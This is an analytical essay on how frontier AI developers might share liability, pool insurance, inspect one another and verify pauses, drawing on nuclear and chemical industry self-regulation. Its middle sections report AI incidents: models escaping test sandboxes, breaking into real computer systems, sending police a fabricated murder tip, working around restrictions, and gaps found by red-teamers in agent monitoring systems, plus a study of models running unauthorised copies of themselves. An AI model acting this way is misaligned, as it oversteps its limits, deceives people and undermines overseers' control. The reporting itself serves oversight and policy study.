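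The absence of another American meltdown after Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before that accident, and they ran for roughly 3,000 more by 2010. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, a single meltdown in those 3,400 reactor-years would still have had a 12 per cent chance of falling in the first 400. Davis-Besse in Ohio also had a near miss in 2002, where acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid over several years.

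### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act together. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies.

In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also lobbied for the industry, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. They had to follow more than 100 management practices, such as working continually to reduce waste. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's directors described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association could expel a member but had never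 done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether gentle pressure was enough. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was and adjusting for plant size and product type. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as Olson's theory would suggest, since they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in the same business were also more likely to belong, perhaps because membership made them look as careful as everyone else.

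Members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and there is weaker evidence that, relative to similar plants, they reduced them more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

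The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it, in which case it did more to push non-members to improve than to discipline members.

Chemical executives, like nuclear ones, pressed laggards at industry meetings. But they had only each company's self-assessment, whereas INPO's grades came from a team that had visited the plant. The chemical industry could also protect its reputation by persuading the public that it was safe, without changing how its plants operated. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders.

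The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later required members to hire outside auditors, and certification became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a study of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, a study by Li, Khanna and Vidovic of 1,136 plants over the same years, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

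Because accidents are rare, the second study could have missed a real improvement. The result for emissions is harder to dismiss, since plants report them every year. The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, audits confirm that a company has implemented the programme's requirements. In the 1990s version, at least, a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

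## Proposals to make frontier AI developers pay for one another

Frontier AI developers already share a reputation, much as nuclear utilities and chemical companies do. Several writers propose that they also share the cost of a catastrophe. The most direct proposal is Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest.

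The worst accidents could cost far more than any developer owns, which would leave every developer judgment-proof against them. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Friedman warns that someone might use AI to release a more dangerous virus.

### Shared residual liability

Suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar, Maple and Oak are the only frontier developers. Ash has $40 billion and causes $140 billion of damage. Ash pays its $40 billion, and the other four pay the remaining $100 billion.

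Friedman took the idea from insurance guaranty associations, which divide costs among insurers in proportion to their premiums. Developers would instead pay in proportion to how risky they are, which a formula might estimate from their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. The aim is to reward safer companies with smaller shares, but these inputs measure how big a developer is rather than how careful it is. A developer would reduce its share by training a smaller model, but not by doubling its safety testing.

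In the simplest version, rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. This doesn't add to moral hazard, because Ash loses $40 billion whether its rivals pay the remaining damages or the victims go uncompensated for them. But it also gives Ash little new reason to be careful, so most of the improvement has to come from what its rivals do.

Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the liable developer goes bankrupt. Bankrupting a developer that is close to a safety breakthrough might do more harm than good, and its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner. Rivals could start paying once the developer's liability reaches a fixed sum or a percentage of what it can pay, or when an official decides they should. With a threshold of $20 billion in the example, Ash would lose half as much and its rivals would owe $120 billion. This would weaken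 Ash's incentive to be careful. To restore some of it, the law could treat the rivals' payments as a loan that Ash must repay, or restrict Ash's access to government grants.

Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard could be "a sort of feature, not a bug". Today the public bears the cost when a developer risks harm it could not pay for. If rivals had to bear that cost, and expected Ash to grow careless as a result, they would have more reason to press Ash to behave. This argument about the rivals' motives is sound, but the lower trigger also removes some of the care Ash would have taken without supervision. The rivals can make up for that only if they can see what Ash is doing and make it stop.

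Rivals also have nothing to fear unless courts hold Ash liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had been careful. The group's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorise joint and several liability "across the AI value chain". A developer and a business that builds on its model might then have to pay for each other, but two rival developers would not.

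*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. It calls for experts with the power to investigate developers before anything goes wrong.

### A compulsory insurer

Trout doubts that a charge developers pay only after a disaster would make them organise. Congress imposed such a charge on nuclear operators in 1975, when it amended the Price-Anderson Act to make them cover one another's largest losses. The operators set up their own inspectorate and mutual insurer only after the accident at Three Mile Island. But the charge was $5 million per reactor, too little to justify much monitoring, so the example is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a charge of billions.

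The alternative is to make developers buy insurance in advance. Trout proposes a requirement that would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and cover only specified catastrophes. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because it would do little to restrain its owner.

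Ordinary insurers would probably not sell this much cover. Trout concluded from conversations with them that a few might offer several hundred million dollars, for 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. Cover of $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million. The market would probably fail much above $500 million. The developers would therefore have a strong reason to form a mutual, which could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies cover them through a joint pool, at a higher price.

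Trout thinks developers neglect rare disasters because they are racing for customers and their founders tend to be overconfident, more than because they lack money. He suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would probably behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. An insurer is not in the race for customers, so it can insist on precautions that no developer would take alone.

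A $2 billion mutual would do more to set standards than to compensate victims. If five equal members shared a $2 billion claim, each would pay $400 million. Cutting the yearly chance of that claim by 0.1 percentage points would save each member an expected $400,000 a year, or $2 million in total. That would pay for a few inspectors but would give the members' executives little reason to investigate one another.

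*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a mutual as part of a larger structure, in which private insurers would pay the first part of a loss and the government would cover what the industry could not. American nuclear insurance already works in layers, with about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from reactor operators and the government behind them. The paper also suggests catastrophe bonds and shared residual liability. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that a mutual enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

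Some of these authors have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells it, though he did the research for his 2025 paper before he joined and without the company's funding. Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded AIUC, according to the author notes in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which they wrote with Trout. The blueprint's authors include staff of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim in it.

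Afroze proposes organising pools by industry, modelled on shipowners' clubs. Finance, health care and recruitment would each have a pool that included the companies selling AI systems and the organisations using them. Membership would be compulsory for large users, such as an employer whose AI made more than 10,000 hiring decisions a year. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from members who had broken its rules. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and outside reinsurers would cover the rest.

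These pools, like the Shipowners' Club, would probably have far too many members for any one of them to gain by monitoring another. They might handle everyday failures well, but they would leave the monitoring to paid managers.

### Insurers and investors as monitors

Insurers may be poor monitors of AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base this view on cyber insurance, which did little to make its customers safer. Most victims of cyberattacks did not have to report them, so insurers lacked data. They judged customers' security largely by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, which gave customers little reason to pay for better safeguards. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came up in court.

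Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to assess, and would rather make companies report risks and incidents. They praise a 2025 California law that requires such reports. The law caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and that an insurer can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it, which was not possible with a nuclear reactor. He adds that insurers can price rare disasters when they have to. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. He argues that even crude premiums that rise with a developer's size would slow the race by making rapid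 expansion more expensive.

That last reply is a large concession, because a premium that ignores precautions does not reward them. The case for a mutual is stronger on inspections. Cyber insurers kept theirs light partly because customers could move to a less demanding competitor. Developers that had to join a single mutual could not do that, although they would own it and could vote for gentler inspections.

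Outside insurers are withdrawing from AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

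Investors could take some of this risk instead. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a fund, and the developer would pay them a high return. If a specified disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money. An independent index of each developer's safety would set part of the return, so a careless developer would pay more.

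The proposal assumes that investors in the bonds would demand 10 to 14 per cent a year for a risk that costs them 2 per cent on average. At those rates, if five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Developers would disclose more about their systems, because investors would not buy the bonds otherwise.

Unlike a rival, a bondholder gains no customers when a developer fails. But bondholders know much less about AI than rivals do, and would depend on whoever compiled the index. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to do the costly work of auditing each developer. A bond that paid out when losses across the industry passed some total would avoid disputes over which developer was to blame, but it would also spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

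### How many developers, and what they could pay

AI Frontiers lists five major developers that might take part: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Grameen's borrowing groups also have five members. The market is even more concentrated, with three companies supplying the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

These companies have become much better able to pay. In 2025, Trout asked which of them could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $2 billion, might not have survived it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, and its cash flow had been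 positive in the first half of the year. It had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

A developer this rich could pay for most industrial accidents by itself. Its rivals would have to contribute only if a catastrophe cost more than it could pay, and a large enough catastrophe would exhaust their money too. If each of the five had $131 billion, together they could pay $655 billion, about 4 per cent of the estimated American cost of Covid-19. They could pay even less if a flaw common to several models ruined more than one of them.

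The whole group would be judgment-proof against a catastrophe that large. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests punitive damages as a remedy when a single company is judgment-proof. Trout and colleagues describe a version in which a developer would pay, after a near miss, for the disaster that might have happened. If an accident did little harm but had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the developer might owe $10 billion, which it could pay.

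Nobody would collect payment after human extinction. Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its S-1 filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That is plausible where both have the same causes, such as a developer losing control of a model. But no payment would deter developers from taking a risk that could cause only extinction, not a smaller catastrophe.

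### Who would watch Ash

Suppose any one of Ash's rivals could cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by spending $20 million a year on monitoring Ash. The four rivals would together owe $100 billion if the catastrophe happened, so the monitoring would reduce their combined expected liability by $100 million a year.

| Developer | Share of the bill | Average yearly saving | Worth monitoring alone? |
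|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 50% | $50 million | Yes |
| Cedar | 30% | $30 million | Yes |
| Maple | 15% | $15 million | No |
| Oak | 5% | $5 million | No |

If monitoring cost $40 million, only Birch would do it alone. With equal shares, each rival would save only $25 million by monitoring, so none would do it alone. Friedman's formula charges bigger developers more, which creates the kind of large member that Olson expected to act for the group.

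So far this treats developers like villagers who guarantee one another's loans. But a villager does not usually profit when a neighbour's crop fails, whereas Birch might win Ash's customers. Birch's real stake is what it would owe, plus the harm to its own reputation, minus the profit from the business it would gain. Suppose that a catastrophe at Ash would have these effects on Birch, in billions of dollars:

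| Whom the public blames | Birch owes | Harm to its reputation | Business gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, without shared liability | 0 | 15 | 40 | -25 |
| Ash, with shared liability | 50 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| All developers, without shared liability | 0 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| All developers, with shared liability | 50 | 60 | 10 | 100 |

If the public blames only Ash, Birch gains $25 billion from the catastrophe unless it has to share liability. With shared liability it loses $25 billion, so monitoring saves it $25 million a year and is just worth the $20 million cost. If Cedar's reputation and new business are also three-fifths of Birch's, monitoring saves Cedar only $15 million a year, half as much as before, so it no longer has enough at stake to monitor.

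Birch's incentive also depends on how much of the bill Ash leaves unpaid. If Ash could pay more, leaving its rivals to cover only $40 billion, Birch would owe $20 billion and come out $5 billion ahead. Shared liability therefore gives Birch no reason to prevent accidents that Ash can mostly pay for on its own.

If the public blames every developer for harm that Ash causes, Birch has reason to monitor Ash even without shared liability. American utilities were in this position after Three Mile Island. Most served their own regions, so they could not easily take one another's customers. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, by contrast, its clients had to hire other auditors.

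This also affects when rivals should start paying. If they pay only after Ash is bankrupt, its customers have to go elsewhere, but if they pay once Ash has lost $20 billion, Ash may survive and keep most of its customers. Birch would then owe $60 billion, and if it won only $10 billion of business, its net loss would rise from $25 billion to $65 billion. Requiring rivals to pay earlier makes Ash less careful but gives Birch much more reason to watch it.

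The developers that gain most from Ash's failure may also owe the least. Suppose Oak is small but sells almost the same product as Ash. It might owe $5 billion and lose $1.5 billion through damage to its reputation, but gain $12 billion in business. If Oak's engineers noticed a dangerous flaw in Ash's model, Oak would be $5.5 billion better off if they said nothing and the catastrophe happened.

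## What AI developers can see of one another and how they could punish carelessness

An AI developer can buy access to a rival's released models and test them like any other customer. But it cannot watch the rival train a new model, see how the rival's staff use unreleased models, or check how well the rival guards those models against theft. Much of the carelessness that could lead to a catastrophe would happen where competitors cannot see it.

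### Testing a rival's released models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and that August both published the results under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Each gave the other access through its ordinary developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed so testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

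Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as developing biological weapons, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude on most tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, and that they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to get round their safeguards. Both companies published faults in a competitor's product and admitted that the competitor did better in some respects.

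All six models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. It also revealed nothing about how either company trained or guarded its models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a further agreement.

### What developers find out about themselves

Developers have trouble seeing their own failures, let alone a rival's. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in its own records. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake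 had left them connected.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs. If each run left one transcript, a rival given a random million of the 481 million would have had about a 1.4 per cent chance of getting any of the seven. Birch's engineers might be better than a government inspector at recognising a dangerous transcript, but that would not help them much unless they could search all of Ash's records.

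People affected by a model's actions may not notice them either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned the murder. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or buying anything, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

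The public learned of the tip on 9 October, nearly twelve weeks after the model sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described it alongside other cases, in which models ran commands on outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases had done little harm. It told the White House and the government agencies involved but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that a rival could not check most of the report.

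### What developers have to disclose

Anthropic publishes a report on each model at release and a wider report on risks every three to six months. Like the chemical companies' self-assessments, these reports contain what the company has found and chosen to include.

California's 2025 law normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state after discovering it. But the state can keep those reports from the public, so rivals may learn little from them. A false tip that hurt nobody would probably not count as a critical incident.

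Developers can also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum can spread a warning quickly, but it relies on members to volunteer it. Members have a reason not to report their own mistakes, because doing so embarrasses them and mainly helps the other members.

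Competition law makes developers more cautious about what they tell each other. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers could break antitrust law by sharing safety research directly, and that a government body or private overseer should therefore pass the information on. An intermediary would also more easily share a lesson without revealing whose mistake it was, as the law firms' mutual insurer does.

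### Letting an inspector in

METR's recent work shows that developers will let outsiders see a great deal. Its researchers have worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, on terms that differed from one review to the next:

| Subject of the review | Time allowed | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | Three weeks | Substantial access to systems, with staff available for questions | Covered only some of the systems |
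| An attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face | Two days at first, then two further visits | Data on what the agents did, and new experiments | OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents | Three weeks | Code, monitoring instructions, documents and about a dozen interviews | Covered the system only as it stood on 21 July |
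| Anthropic's four security incidents | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree | Transcripts from before and after the incidents, and staff free to discuss confidential matters | Covers particular incidents, not the whole company |

METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the result as a 61-page report for OpenAI's own researchers and security staff. The public got a shorter account. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. They found several gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the gaps that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked. An earlier review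 at Anthropic also found weaknesses, and METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed some of them.

These reviews were cheap. Two people working for three weeks at $10,000 a week each would cost $60,000, whereas the previous section's example assumed that monitoring Ash would cost $20 million a year. Continuous inspection would cost far more than a single visit, but the main obstacle is getting Ash's permission.

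Ash has good reason to refuse visits from its rivals' engineers. Suppose that losing its research secrets would cost Ash $1 billion. If visiting engineers from Birch had a 30 per cent chance of learning those secrets, the visit would cost Ash $300 million on average. A hired inspector with a 1 per cent chance of leaking them would cost only $10 million. Nuclear utilities had less to lose by lending one another engineers, because most did not compete for the same customers.

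A hired inspector who visits several developers can also compare them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a study of whether AI systems could start running unauthorised copies of themselves inside AI companies. METR worked on the study with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and one of its testers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. None of these companies could have made the comparison alone. The study also covered unreleased models, which rivals cannot buy access to.

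### Who chooses the inspector

Outside auditors may soon become routine. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed with the White House to hire them by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The six companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, and to aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by then to review compliance. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

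Each company is to hire its own auditor, which could make the auditor less independent. If Ash's business earns an auditor $5 million a year in profit, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that business by 50 percentage points, an honest but harsh report costs the auditor $2.5 million a year on average. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to several proposed systems of licensed private inspectors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed inspectors who also report to federal overseers. A Connecticut pilot may approve up to five inspecting organisations. In both cases, developers would typically choose and pay whoever certifies them. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that overlooked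 a danger would lose its own money.

A pool of developers could weaken the conflict by choosing the inspector together. In a pool of five equal members, Ash would pay only a fifth of the fee and cast only a fifth of the votes. The other four would want an accurate report on Ash if they had to pay for its accidents, but all five might still prefer lenient inspections.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared safety standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspectorate, it would have no regulator backing it.

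### Who would punish a careless developer

AI developers can punish a careless competitor most easily by publicizing its carelessness. Suppose Ash is careless and Birch, a competing developer, finds out. If customers would leave Ash for Birch, Birch gains by exposing Ash and may do so too readily, so the public has reason to discount its accusations. If the public would instead blame every developer, Birch loses by speaking up. An inspector that sells no AI models has neither problem, provided its contract allows it to publish.

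A pool could also charge careless members more. The others would vote for this because they would pay less. But it is hard to make the charge large enough to deter carelessness. Suppose five members each pay $100 million a year, and the pool raises the payment of one careless member, Ash, by half. The other four save $12.5 million each. But if Ash earns $500 million by releasing a model a month early, it will not wait just to avoid paying an extra $50 million.

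Trout notes that insurers can also refuse to pay claims when a policyholder has broken the terms of its policy. The other members would save money by doing this, but the victims of a catastrophe would go unpaid once Ash's own money ran out. The pool could pay the victims first and then try to recover the money from Ash, but Ash would have little left if it were bankrupt.

Expulsion would be a much stronger threat if the law made membership a condition of training frontier models, because Ash would have to stop training them and its rivals would take its customers. But those rivals would then be tempted to expel a strong competitor by calling it careless. Chen (2026) describes a similar worry in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, that the largest developers will write safety rules whose costs smaller ones cannot afford. If the pool were voluntary, Ash might even welcome expulsion,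 because it would no longer have to pay for the others' accidents or admit their inspectors. Clearinghouse members feared expulsion because they needed the daily exchange. A pool of AI developers would need to offer something just as useful, such as insurance that members could not buy elsewhere.

Refusing to share safety research with Ash would hurt the members that refused, because they would have to help pay for any accident that the research could have prevented. Withholding commercial access makes more sense. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety testing.

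Chip and cloud companies could stop a developer more directly, since nobody can train a frontier model without computing power. A supplier that refused to serve Ash would lose Ash's payments unless it could sell the same capacity to someone else. When chips are scarce it probably could, perhaps to Birch. Refusing Ash would then cost the supplier little, but it would reward the rival that had requested the refusal, and a court might treat such a request as an illegal boycott. Suppliers also have their own interests. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, is one of the White House accord's six signatories, but the largest cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, are not.

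Birch could instead report Ash to the government. Birch would lose little by doing so, and officials may be able to demand records that Birch has no right to see. Officials would also be less likely than Birch to profit from Ash's punishment. However, Birch would need some evidence to start with, and Ash holds most of it. Inspectors who must report to the government, as under the FRONTIER Act, would have that evidence and would not have to wait for a competitor to come forward.

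### Reasons to keep quiet

If Birch reported Ash, Ash could report Birch in return. Suppose each knows of an incident at the other, and exposing it would bring the accuser $300 million in new business and cost the accused $1 billion. If an accusation is sure to provoke one in return, the first accuser ends up $700 million worse off, so both stay quiet. They need no written side contract to do so, and their silence would be easier to sustain among five companies that expect to deal with each other for years than among thousands of shipowners.

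In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search for incidents of its own and publish them, and Anthropic then used details of OpenAI's incident to design tests for its models. These events do not suggest a general agreement to stay silent. But each company mostly revealed its own failures, and could choose when and how much to disclose. That is easier than exposing a rival, and it leaves out any failures the company has not found.

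Outsiders who are free to publish can disclose problems that all the developers would rather keep quiet. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. METR had less freedom in its account of the Hugging Face attack (METR 2026). It could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. METR kept the right to tell readers whether it thought important information was missing.

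### Checking a pause

Several developers have slowed down voluntarily, which raises the question of whether their rivals could verify this. Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026, and in August it said it had paused some training and tests after its security incidents. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

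Rivals can easily see whether Anthropic releases a model, but not whether it has delayed training one. Its smaller-scale research continues and keeps its computers busy, so an outsider watching a data centre's electricity use could not be sure what the computers were doing. A company might also announce a delay to a project that was already late. An inspector with access to the training records could tell what the computers were doing, but would need the earlier plans to tell whether the project was already late.

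Whether Birch would match a pause depends on whether each company can check the other. Suppose that when either Ash or Birch pauses for six weeks, the lower risk of a catastrophe is worth $300 million to each of them. If only one pauses, it loses $1.2 billion of business to the other. Birch's gain or loss is then:

| Birch's choice | If Ash pauses | If Ash continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $600 million | -$900 million |
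| Continue | $1.5 billion | Nothing |

Birch and Ash each do better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to none. If Ash promises to pause only while Birch does, the outcome depends on how fast Ash would discover a breach. If the gains build up evenly over the six weeks, Birch would earn $600 million by cheating for about 17 days, the same as by keeping its promise, so an inspector would have to catch it sooner. This should be possible for a large training run, which occupies many thousands of chips, but not if the inspector visits once a year. OpenAI's pause lasted only eleven days, which would have left little time to arrange an inspection.

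A delay by one company also achieves little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Lawfulness matters because competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law, even if their motive is safety. Chen reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's earlier call to slow down, but their endorsements included nothing an inspector could check.

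### Developers outside the pool

Any agreement among the leading American companies would leave out some capable developers, including Chinese companies whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are some months behind the best closed ones. Suppose the best outsider is four months behind and keeps working while the pool's members pause for six weeks. The members' lead falls to about two and a half months, and a third such pause would eliminate it. The outsider might also slow down if it depends partly on copying the leaders, but the members could not count on that.

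Members would be reluctant to punish one another with long delays, since an outsider might gain the most. They could require their business customers to use only models from the pool, but this would not affect people who download an outside model and run it themselves. The American government can restrict chip exports, but this slows foreign developers whether or not they are careful, so it gives them little reason to take more care.

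Rivals can more easily inspect an open-weight model than a closed one, because they can download it, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like without the developer's permission. Although they still cannot see how the developer trained it or what the developer is building next, members of the pool may therefore find a dangerous flaw in an outsider's open-weight model sooner than in one another's models. But they could not make the outsider withdraw it, and copies already downloaded would remain in use even if the outsider did.
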